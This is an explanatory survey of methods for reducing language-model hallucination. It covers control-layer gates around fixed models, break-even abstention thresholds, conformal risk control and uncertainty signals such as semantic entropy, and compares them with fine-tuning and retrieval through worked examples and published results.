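# Reducing Hallucination with Gates and Prompts Around a Fixed Language Model, Compared with Fine-Tuning and Retrieval

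## What a control layer around a fixed model is

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token using probabilities it computes from the text so far and its weights, the numbers learned in training. The output is usually fluent, but some fluent claims are false or have no support in the text the user supplied. Researchers call these claims hallucinations.

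Developers who want fewer hallucinations have roughly three options. They can train the model further, which is fine-tuning. They can fetch documents and place them in the prompt, which is retrieval. Or they can leave the model unchanged and put software around it that rewrites the prompt, estimates whether an answer can be trusted, checks the draft, or withholds it. This software is called a control layer, or wrapper, and the model is called fixed because nobody changes its weights for the task. Wrappers appeal most to people who rent a model over the internet and cannot change its weights.

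Any of these methods can lower a reported hallucination rate, whether by adding information, changing how the model behaves, or only choosing which of its answers reach the user. A wrapper that blocks doubtful answers can greatly reduce the number of false ones without giving the model any new information.

### Factual error and unfaithfulness

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition covers two failures that need different remedies. A factual error is a false claim about the world, while an unfaithful answer is one that the supplied text does not support, whether or not it is true.

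Suppose a user attaches a port authority's 2023 report, which lists Ortiz as director, and asks who the director is now. Lind replaced Ortiz in 2025. The answer "Ortiz" is faithful to the document but false, "Lind" is true but unsupported by the document, and any other name is both false and unsupported. A reply that Ortiz was director in 2023, and that the report doesn't show who holds the post today, avoids both errors. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) opens with a very similar case and adds that "Ortiz" becomes the right answer if the user asks who held the office according to the document.

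So the same word can be a hallucination or a correct reply depending on what the user wanted. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a reference world (what counts as true), a view (the part of that world the model can observe) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Together these determine whether each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. "Ortiz" is therefore correct if the reference is the 2023 report, but a hallucination if it is the present-day port. Their rule is narrower than common usage because it counts an added detail that no source confirms or contradicts as unknown, while a summarisation researcher would usually call it unfaithful. They also acknowledge that open-ended questions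 have no complete reference world, so someone has to construct a bounded one, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia.

Beyond this point, papers define their terms inconsistently. Alansari and Luqman use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that the source cannot verify. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for output with no grounding in the training data, and argues that the split between faithfulness and factuality confuses where an error came from with the standard used to judge it. That seems right as far as it goes, since "Ortiz" might come from the attached report or from stale training data, and the label "factual error" doesn't distinguish the two. For someone building a wrapper, though, the standard matters more than the origin, because it determines what a check has to compare the answer with. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with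 Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the distinction that judging factuality requires an external oracle, while judging hallucination requires only the evidence that the model was supposed to use. Software that has the 2023 report and a draft answer can test whether the report supports the answer, but it cannot detect from them that Ortiz left, because neither text records it.

### One request through a wrapped model

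The port question could go through a wrapper that only takes in text and returns text.

Before generation, the wrapper has the question, the attached report and any earlier conversation. It can rewrite the question, add an instruction to decline if the report does not answer it, or pass the request to a router. The router sends each request down one of several paths, such as a direct answer, a check, a search or a larger model. A date rule could catch the mismatch between "now" and 2023. Because there is no answer to judge yet, any estimate of risk must be based on the input.

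While the model generates, a wrapper with a text interface can act on at most the words as they arrive. Once the draft is finished, the wrapper can compare it with the report, ask the same question again, rephrase the question, or send a verification prompt, which asks the model to check, question or revise the draft. Repeating, rephrasing and verifying each require at least one more model call, and all three rely on the same model and the same report unless someone adds an outside source.

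At release, the wrapper has the draft and any scores from earlier steps. A gate compares a score with a threshold and either releases the answer or blocks it. Declining to answer is called abstention, whether the model declines in its own reply or a gate enforces it. A gate cannot correct an answer, so if it blocks "Ortiz", the user gets no name.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a small system of this type. It combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with an external gate that uses three scores, each between 0 and 1:

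- A, self-consistency: the software collects three answers to the question and takes the share that agree with the majority.
- P, paraphrase stability: it rewords the question and measures how far the new answer overlaps in meaning with the old one.
- C, citation coverage: it counts the share of content words in the answer that also occur in the supplied text, or zero if there is no text.

The gate then computes a support deficit, S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3, and blocks the answer if S exceeds 0.55. None of this requires access to the model's internals.

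Hintsanen tested the system on 50 items with three older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o). On ten of the items, two sources contradicted each other and the right response was to abstain. The gate alone let through wrong answers on seven of these ten items for each of the two GPT-4o models. The models had consistently followed one source, and their answers scored at least 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C. Even an answer with all three minimum scores would have an S of about 0.54, just under the threshold. The port question looks vulnerable in the same way. A model that copies "Ortiz" from the report every time would score well on agreement, stability and overlap with the text, and none of these scores would take the date into account.

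Providers decide how much a text interface reveals, and the major ones now reveal less than researchers often assume. Many published uncertainty scores use log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for the tokens it chose. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities and the temperature setting, which controls how random the sampling is, unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so a wrapper around either cannot get token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface to Claude in OpenAI's format, lists log probabilities as ignored, permits only one answer per request, and rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. A wrapper can still collect several answers by sending several requests, but Hintsanen sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which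 a developer could not reproduce on these models.

### Fixed models with deeper access

Researchers who run a fixed model on their own machines can intervene while it generates text, without changing its weights. They can adjust either the token scores or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. These methods serve the same purpose as wrappers, but a customer who gets only text back cannot use them.

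Context-aware decoding, one of the methods Huang reviews, adjusts token scores. At each step the model makes two predictions, one with the supplied passage in the prompt (p₊) and one without it (p₋). The decoder then scores each candidate word w as a·log p₊(w) − b·log p₋(w), where a and b set the strength of the contrast. The contrast favours words that the passage makes more likely over words that are equally likely without it. This helps when a model ignores a good source. In the port case, though, it would push the model towards "Ortiz", because the outdated report makes that word more likely. Huang makes the same point about a passage with a wrong date, where the contrast can increase both faithfulness to the passage and factual error.

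Some text interfaces have given callers limited control over token scores. Microsoft's API reference describes a setting called "logit_bias" that lets a caller add a number between −100 and 100 to the raw score of a chosen token before sampling. Values at the extremes ban the token or force it. The caller has to choose the tokens in advance, so the setting can't replace comparing two predictions at every step.

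*You Only Pass Once* (2026) uses a model's hidden states (its activations at a given point) to decide whether the model should answer. The method averages the hidden states over contexts that contain the answer, subtracts the average over contexts that do not, and uses the difference as a fixed direction. It abstains when a new request's hidden state scores low along that direction. On four question-answering datasets with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, decisions about whether to answer were 83% accurate when the direction came from the same dataset. Accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on average when the direction came from a different dataset. The method also did better than asking the model whether its context was sufficient. The weights stay frozen, but the method is not a wrapper because it has to read the hidden states.

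### A map of the field

Huang's review covers 116 works on what developers can change for a particular request after training, and sorts them by what they act on. Retrieval is within its scope because it also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

| Family | What the method changes | Access that Huang's examples need | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input evidence | Documents in the prompt | Text interface | 11 |
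| Token scores | Probabilities of the next token | Token scores or readouts from inner layers | 23 |
| Internal states | Activations inside the model | Hooks into the running model | 48 |
| Claim revision | Claims in a finished draft | Text interface | 5 |
| Answer policy | Whether to answer, and how much to assert | Text interface | 3 |

The remaining 26 works are benchmarks, surveys and other supporting studies. Wrappers that check drafts or withhold answers belong mostly in the last two rows, which together contain eight works. That number is low partly because of how Huang selected studies. Huang concentrates on activation steering, acknowledges keeping more studies of the model's internals than of answer policy, and warns against reading the counts as a census of the field. The review is therefore more useful for seeing where wrappers fit among competing methods than for judging how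 well they work.

Huang also grades methods by the preparation they need. T0 methods use existing components directly, T1 methods estimate a statistic or threshold from examples, T2 methods train an auxiliary model, and T3 methods update the main model. Of the 44 methods at the core of the review, 32 are T0 and 12 are T1. Preparation is separate from access, so a gate can work entirely through a text interface and still need a few hundred labelled answers from the right setting before anyone can choose a sensible threshold.

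*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a coarser scheme that separates detection, mitigation (improving or trimming existing output) and prevention (changing the data or the training). This works well for draft repair and fine-tuning. An instruction to abstain, added to the prompt before generation, fits neither mitigation nor prevention as defined there, which is a reason to prefer Huang's scheme for wrappers.

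### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further. Trainers either show the model examples of the answers they want or score its answers and reward the better ones. The new weights affect every later request, including whether the model declines to answer. Fine-tuning needs no extra software at run time, but it requires training data and either access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. Alansari and Luqman group it with changes to architecture and training objectives, separately from methods based on prompts, retrieval or reasoning.

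Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the prompt, before or during generation. Like a wrapper, it leaves the weights unchanged, but it adds evidence. A search that finds the port authority's current staff page adds Lind's name to the prompt, which rereading the 2023 report would not do. Huang breaks retrieval into three decisions: which evidence to seek, which source to trust, and which passages the model uses. A bad choice at any of them can produce the same wrong name.

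In practice one piece of software often does both jobs, searching first and gating afterwards. It is still useful to measure their effects separately, because otherwise a gain from a new document gets attributed to the gate. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, retrieval changes the model's view of the reference world. External verifiers, abstention training and calibration (agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right) change how a system judges or expresses truth, or its incentives. Other training can improve the model's internal picture of the world. They illustrate the difference with a web-browsing agent whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted.

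### Counting what a gate does

A gate removes some wrong answers and some right ones, so its effect takes several numbers to describe. Coverage is the share of requests that receive an answer. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Joint risk is the share of all requests that receive a wrong answer, which makes it the product of the other two:

joint risk = coverage × selective risk

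A false abstention is the withholding of an answer that would have been right.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A gate blocks 70% of the wrong answers (210) and 10% of the right ones (70). That leaves 720 answers, 90 of them wrong. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a gate that blocks the same number of answers at random.

| | No gate | The gate | Random blocking |
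|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers given | 300 | 90 | 216 |
| Right answers lost | 0 | 70 | 196 |
| Coverage | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Selective risk | 30% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Joint risk | 30% | 9% | 21.6% |

Random blocking lowers joint risk by more than a quarter because the system answers fewer questions. Selective risk does not change, which shows that the gate is useless. But a gate can also make selective risk very low by answering only the easiest questions, and selective risk is undefined at zero coverage. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the working gate cuts wrong answers by 70%, or that it lowers the error rate from 30% to 12.5%, without mentioning that right answers also fall from 700 to 630.

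The balance depends on the model as well as the gate. If a better model gets only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the same gate with unchanged blocking rates stops 35 wrong answers and discards 95 right ones.

Published results often need to be broken down this way. Hintsanen reports that GPT-4o with the gate alone had an 18% hallucination rate. This is a joint risk, because it counts nine hallucinated answers out of all 50 items. The system answered only 19 items, so its selective risk was 47%. Adding the abstention instruction raised accuracy to 98%, but Hintsanen counts correct abstentions as accurate and built the test so that the system should abstain on 40 of the 50 items. That version answered nine questions, all correctly, and declined one of the ten it should have answered.

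## The rule for answering or withholding

How strict a gate should be depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Someone choosing a restaurant may prefer a guess to no answer, while a pharmacist checking a dose would not. Once a developer quantifies that difference, they can easily calculate the minimum confidence at which an answer is worth releasing.

### The break-even probability

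Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

This is above zero only when p exceeds λ / (1 + λ), so the system should answer above that value and abstain below it. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 0.9. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 99 gives 0.99. With no penalty, the system should give any answer that has some chance of being right.

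A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to keep an existing gate. In the earlier example, the gate blocked 210 wrong answers and 70 right ones out of 1,000. That saves 210λ points and loses 70, so the gate raises the score if λ is above 1/3. With the stronger model, it blocked 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so λ has to be above about 2.7. A developer who sets λ at 1 should therefore use this gate with the weaker model and remove it from the stronger one.

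### Chow's reject option

The idea predates language models. To find the best system for machine reading of printed characters, Chow (1957) treated the problem as a statistical decision with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings.

Researchers now usually write Chow's rule in terms of losses. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form in which a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c and a correct prediction has a loss of 0. The best policy is to predict when the most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. This is the break-even rule on a different scale, with c = 1/(1 + λ), so a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to c = 0.1. The value of c can also vary between inputs, so a wrapper could require more certainty about drug doses than about opening hours.

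The rule only requires knowing whether the probability p is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A badly scaled score can therefore work as well as an exact probability if it puts each answer on the correct side of the threshold.

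Errors in the estimated probability matter when they move an answer across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Suppose a model assigns 0.95 confidence to both names and dates, but 95% of the names and only 80% of the dates are right. With λ = 9, each date passes the 0.9 threshold and loses 1 point on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1). A stricter threshold for dates could prevent this. Getting a usable probability from a language model is harder than choosing the threshold.

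### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer to zero. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

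Kalai and colleagues argue that developers teach models to guess when they optimise them for tests that score a guess above an abstention. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search results do not settle the question. Their proof and list of benchmarks show that the incentive exists, but do not measure how much hallucination it causes.

A comparison reported by IBM shows how much a penalty for wrong answers can matter. On SimpleQA, a benchmark where models may decline to answer, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared to beat a smaller version of GPT-5 on accuracy. But it declined much less often and gave wrong answers 75% of the time, so it was right at most 25% of the time. With a penalty of 1, its average score would be −0.5 or lower, which is worse than the 0 a program would score by declining every question.

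Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each test question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This uses the break-even rule in reverse, calculating the penalty from the threshold. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Some human exams have used the same approach, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

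They want the target stated because no single model can do best under every hidden penalty. A small penalty favours a model that answers more often, while a large one favours a model that withholds more often. With a stated target t, one model can do best at every setting by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above t. They call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across several targets. Whether current models adjust to a stated penalty has to be tested separately.

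They also concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which is impractical for a general benchmark because harm depends on the application and its users. The developer of a single product can estimate that harm better. A gate can then apply a penalty of 9 without changing the model, even if training rewarded the model for guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This is true, but avoiding hallucination is easy for a system that can abstain freely. The paper's example is a system that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would answer very few of the questions people ask a chatbot.

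### Answering, asking, searching or deferring

Besides answering or abstaining, a wrapper can often ask the user for more information, search for documents, or defer to a person. Each action has an expected score, and the wrapper can pick the action with the highest. To score a search, it has to estimate how likely the search is to find something and how good the answer would then be, and subtract a penalty for searching.

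Take the port question again, with the 2023 report attached, a draft answer of "Ortiz" and a penalty of 9. The following figures are invented:

- "Ortiz" has a 60% chance of still being right.
- The wrapper can ask whether the user has a newer document. There is a 30% chance that the user does, and asking costs 0.05 points in time and patience.
- It can search for the port's staff page. The search succeeds 80% of the time and costs 0.10.
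- With a newer source, the answer has a 98% chance of being right and is worth 0.98 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.80. Without one, the wrapper abstains.
- An employee would be right 99% of the time, which is worth 0.90, but costs 0.60.

| Action | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Ortiz" | 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 | −3.00 |
| Ask the user | 0.3 × 0.80 − 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Search | 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.10 | 0.54 |
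| Defer to an employee | 0.90 − 0.60 | 0.30 |

Searching is the best choice here. If the chance of finding the page fell below 50%, deferring would be better.

Extra options also raise the threshold for answering directly. An answer now has to be worth more than the best alternative, whose value is V, rather than more than the 0 that abstaining is worth, so the threshold becomes (λ + V) / (1 + λ). With the employee as the only extra option, it rises from 0.9 to 0.93. Adding the search raises it to about 0.95, so a wrapper that kept the 0.9 threshold would give some answers that it should have looked up first.

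Comparing single actions can still miss a good sequence. If the wrapper passed failed searches to the employee instead of abstaining, the search would be worth 0.60 rather than 0.54. The larger difficulty is that this rule needs forecasts of what users, searches and employees will provide, in addition to the one probability per answer that the two-way rule needs. A developer could estimate these from past requests, but they will differ between types of question.

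In a 2025 forum post, one developer proposed a wrapper of this kind in which the user sets penalties for mistakes, follow-up questions and gathering information. The post reports better behaviour but gives no equations or measurements, so it provides no evidence that the approach works.

### Choosing an error rate instead of a penalty

Some developers can't quantify the harm a mistake would do. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where the harm from a wrong decision and from an unnecessary handover are both hard to quantify. The paper's method lets the user choose an acceptable error rate instead. It takes a trained classifier as given, along with a confidence score that only has to rank predictions from less to more reliable, and finds a threshold that keeps selective risk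 (the error rate on the inputs the classifier answers) below the chosen rate.

The method works on a set of labelled examples sorted by score. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to accept more examples; otherwise, it tries a higher one. The upper limit allows for luck in a small sample. For example, if a fixed threshold accepts 300 examples and none is wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still about 1%. Because the method tries several thresholds, it divides the permitted chance of failure among them.

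Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was about 93.5% accurate. They set the threshold using about 5,000 images and tested it on another 5,000. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the true error rate would exceed the calculated limit.

| Target selective risk | Selective risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|
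| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, but the limit achieved may then be far from the target. These results come from image classification, where each picture has one correct label out of ten, so the coverage figures can't be used to predict a language model's coverage on open questions.

A developer can also fix the coverage and minimise the risk, which is the second of two formulations in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024). This suits a company whose staff can handle, say, 20% of requests, because the gate must let the model answer the other 80% whatever the error rate.

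### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, without making assumptions about how the model works. Conformal risk control, one of these methods, can limit the joint risk of a gate:

1. Collect n requests with known answers. Run the fixed model on them and record the confidence score of each answer and whether it is wrong. These requests are the calibration set.
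2. For each possible threshold, count W, the number of wrong answers that would get through.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (W + 1) / (n + 1) is no higher than the target risk.

With 500 calibration items and a target of 5%, at most 24 wrong answers may pass, because (24 + 1) / 501 is just under 0.05. One more would give 26/501, or about 5.2%. The developer goes through the answers from most to least confident and sets the threshold just above the score of the 25th wrong one. With fewer than 19 calibration items, the developer can meet a 5% target only by blocking everything, because the added 1 puts the fraction above 5% even when no wrong answers pass.

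The added 1 stands for the next request, whose correct answer nobody knows yet. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the model gets this request wrong and the gate lets the answer through. At most 25 of the 501 requests can then receive a wrong answer. If the new request is equally likely to be any of the 501, its chance of receiving a wrong answer is at most 25/501. This limit holds even if the confidence score is useless, but the gate would then have to block far more right answers.

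### What the 5% covers

The guarantee concerns joint risk, which is the average loss over all requests when a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer or an abstention counts as 0. Suppose the system gives wrong answers to 24 of 500 requests, for a joint risk of 4.8%. If the gate released 450 answers, about 5% of them are wrong, but if it released only 100, 24% are wrong. A user who sees only the released answers would therefore encounter errors much more often with the second gate, although the joint risk is the same.

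The same argument doesn't apply to selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. Raising a threshold never releases more wrong answers, so joint risk can only fall or stay the same. But selective risk can rise if the stricter threshold removes mostly right answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid this problem by calculating a separate limit for each threshold they try.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. With 500 items and no tied scores, the gate's true joint risk has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point around 5%, and nearly half of calibration sets produce a gate whose risk is slightly above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is stronger in this respect because it limits the chance that a particular threshold is too lenient.

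The bound also does not apply to any single answer or type of question. A system could give wrong answers to 2% of requests on common topics and 32% of requests on rare ones. If nine in ten requests are on common topics, its overall joint risk is 5%, but the risk is still 32% for someone who asks only about rare topics.

Finally, the calibration requests and future requests must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. Otherwise the new request isn't equally likely to be any of the 501, and the argument fails. A developer loses the guarantee by calibrating on trivia questions and then deploying the gate in a law firm, or by rewriting the prompt after calibration.

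### Conformal abstention and conformal factuality

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies this approach to language models. The method samples several answers to the same question, asks the model to judge how similar they are, and uses the agreement as a confidence score. It abstains when the score is below a threshold set using calibration data. According to *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024), calibration changes only the decision to abstain, not the model's answers. The bound therefore comes entirely from choosing which answers to release.

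The method kept the hallucination rate within its bound on several question-answering datasets where the model had no documents to consult. It abstained much less than baselines that use log probabilities on Temporal Sequences, a dataset with long responses, and performed about as well as they did on TriviaQA, where answers are short. Huang classifies the method as one that needs only a text interface, although it requires generating several samples and comparing them.

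To decide which answers are wrong, the conformal abstention method compares each one with a reference answer and treats the two as matching if their similarity is above a second threshold, which it calibrates separately. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* extends the approach so that one calibration set can determine both thresholds together. In either version, the bound depends on the matching rule. If the rule accepts "12 May" as a match for "21 May", the system can meet its target while giving more false answers than the target allows.

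When only part of an answer is doubtful, blocking all of it withholds useful information. Huang describes an alternative called conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. It splits a draft into separate claims, scores the uncertainty of each, and removes the less reliable ones. Calibration determines how much to remove. If a draft gives an event's location and date but only the date is doubtful, the user can still receive the location.

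The guarantee again holds on average over exchangeable examples, and it depends on a reference judgement of whether the source material supports the remaining text. A short, vague answer can satisfy it, so Huang insists on measuring how much information survives as well as how much of it is correct. Deletion can also mislead. If a draft says that Ortiz became director in 2019 and left in 2025, and the method removes only the second claim, the remaining text is true but the reader will probably conclude that Ortiz still runs the port.

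## The uncertainty signals a gate can read

How many right answers a gate has to withhold depends on the quality of its score. A wrapper can build this score from six main signals.

| Signal | What the wrapper collects | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each token in the draft | Log probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The model's rating of its own answer | Text |
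| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same prompt | Text, with some randomness in sampling |
| Stability under paraphrase | Answers to reworded versions of the question | Text |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, grouped by meaning | Text, plus a tool that compares meanings |
| Agreement between models | Answers from two or more models | Text from each model |

### Ranking and calibration

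Researchers usually grade an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. The curve plots the share of wrong answers a gate blocks against the share of right answers it blocks, at every possible threshold. The gate in the earlier example, which blocked 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, is one point on a curve of this kind.

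AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, not how well calibrated the score is. If a model is right 70% of the time and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.70, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the answers tie. A model that assigns 0.98 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is very poorly calibrated.

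A threshold needs a score that ranks answers well, because no cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones if the score mixes them together. The score needs to be calibrated only if the developer calculates the threshold from a penalty, as in the break-even rule. Most of the scores below are not probabilities, so a developer has to set their thresholds from labelled examples.

Developers can also repair calibration afterwards. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test and read GPT-4o's probabilities for the option numbers. They used temperature scaling, which divides the raw token scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With a constant of 4.1, chosen on 1,000 separate questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 5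 percentage points. They state that this step leaves the ranking of questions by confidence unchanged. That is true with two options, but with four it can reorder some questions, because the new probability also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other options. Even so, rescaling does not fix a score that ranks questions badly.

### Token probabilities

The simplest token score adds up the negative log probabilities of the tokens in the draft. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. Long answers get higher scores than short ones, so developers often divide by the number of tokens, which gives 0.34 here. Other scores compare the alternatives at each position, for example by measuring the gap between the two most likely tokens.

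Token probabilities can work very well as a signal when the answer is a single token. In Kumaran and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. Those of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, had an AUROC of only 0.62. A developer therefore can't assume that a signal that works on one model will work on another.

Uncertainty is harder to measure in free text because a model can express one answer in several ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A model that splits its probability among the three looks uncertain, although only the wording varies. A false name can also have a high probability at every token, and this opposite failure is more dangerous.

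Many wrappers cannot use this signal because models such as GPT-6 Astra do not return log probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround in which a separate open-weight model reads the answer and supplies the probabilities. But these probabilities measure the second model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may differ in knowledge or style.

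### Stated confidence

A wrapper can also ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This works through any text interface. The ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did. But the correlation between the two signals was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so a gate might work better with both.

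A related method, P(True), shows the model its main answer beside some alternatives it has generated and reads the probability that the next token is "True". This also needs log probabilities. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. It seemed to improve with model size, and the largest model in that comparison had 70 billion parameters, so the figure may understate how well P(True) works now.

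Both methods rely on the model to detect its own mistakes. If the model learned a wrong date from its training data, it will probably still rate that date highly.

### Agreement and paraphrase

The wrapper can send the same prompt several times and measure how often the answers agree. For short answers, it can use the share that agree, like Hintsanen's A score. For longer answers, it can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the similarity over all pairs.

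*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied this idea to whole passages without consulting any outside source. It samples several more passages from the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original against them. A sentence gets a high hallucination score if the other passages contradict it or do not support it. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists SelfCheckGPT's methods of comparison: similarity of word embeddings, answers to questions about the passage, shared word sequences, a model trained to detect entailment (whether one statement follows from another), and a language model prompted to judge. The prompt method was clearly the best but needed a lot of computation.

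The test set was 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. SelfCheckGPT outperformed the other methods tested, including those that used token probabilities. It works well on biographies because an invented birthplace or employer tends to change from one sample to the next. The method gives each sentence a single label, even though a sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

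A model's answers to the same question can differ and still all be correct. The number of jurors in a criminal trial can be 6, 7, 12 or 15 depending on the jurisdiction, so a model that gives different numbers may be right each time. A gate that blocks such a question withholds correct answers. It would be more useful to ask the user which jurisdiction they mean.

Hintsanen's P score measures paraphrase stability, on the assumption that a model had little basis for an answer that changes when the prompt is reworded. Kumaran and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity in GPT-4o, whose accuracy and confidence varied when they reordered the same four answer options. The wrapper needs only a text interface and some way to reword the prompt. But a careless rewording can change the question, and a model that learned a fact wrongly may give the same wrong answer to every rewording.

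### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread across different meanings. The wrapper samples N answers and groups them by meaning. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, two answers belong together if each entails the other. With p_k as the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

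A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The score would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the score by this maximum to get a number between 0 and 1, which would be 0.35 here.

The score describes the question, so all ten answers have the same 0.80, from those in the group of seven to the single outlier. To check whether a particular draft is typical, a gate has to compare it with the samples separately.

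Counting answers requires only the text of the samples. Another version, which *OpenHalDet* (2026) implements, weights each sample by its probability, so it needs log probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

Their main experiment covered five datasets (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and mathematical word problems) and six open-weight models, with ten samples per question and no supporting documents. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROCs were:

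| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning accounts for the improvement over the entropy of exact wordings. The trained classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, which matters to anyone deploying a gate on questions unlike those it was trained on.

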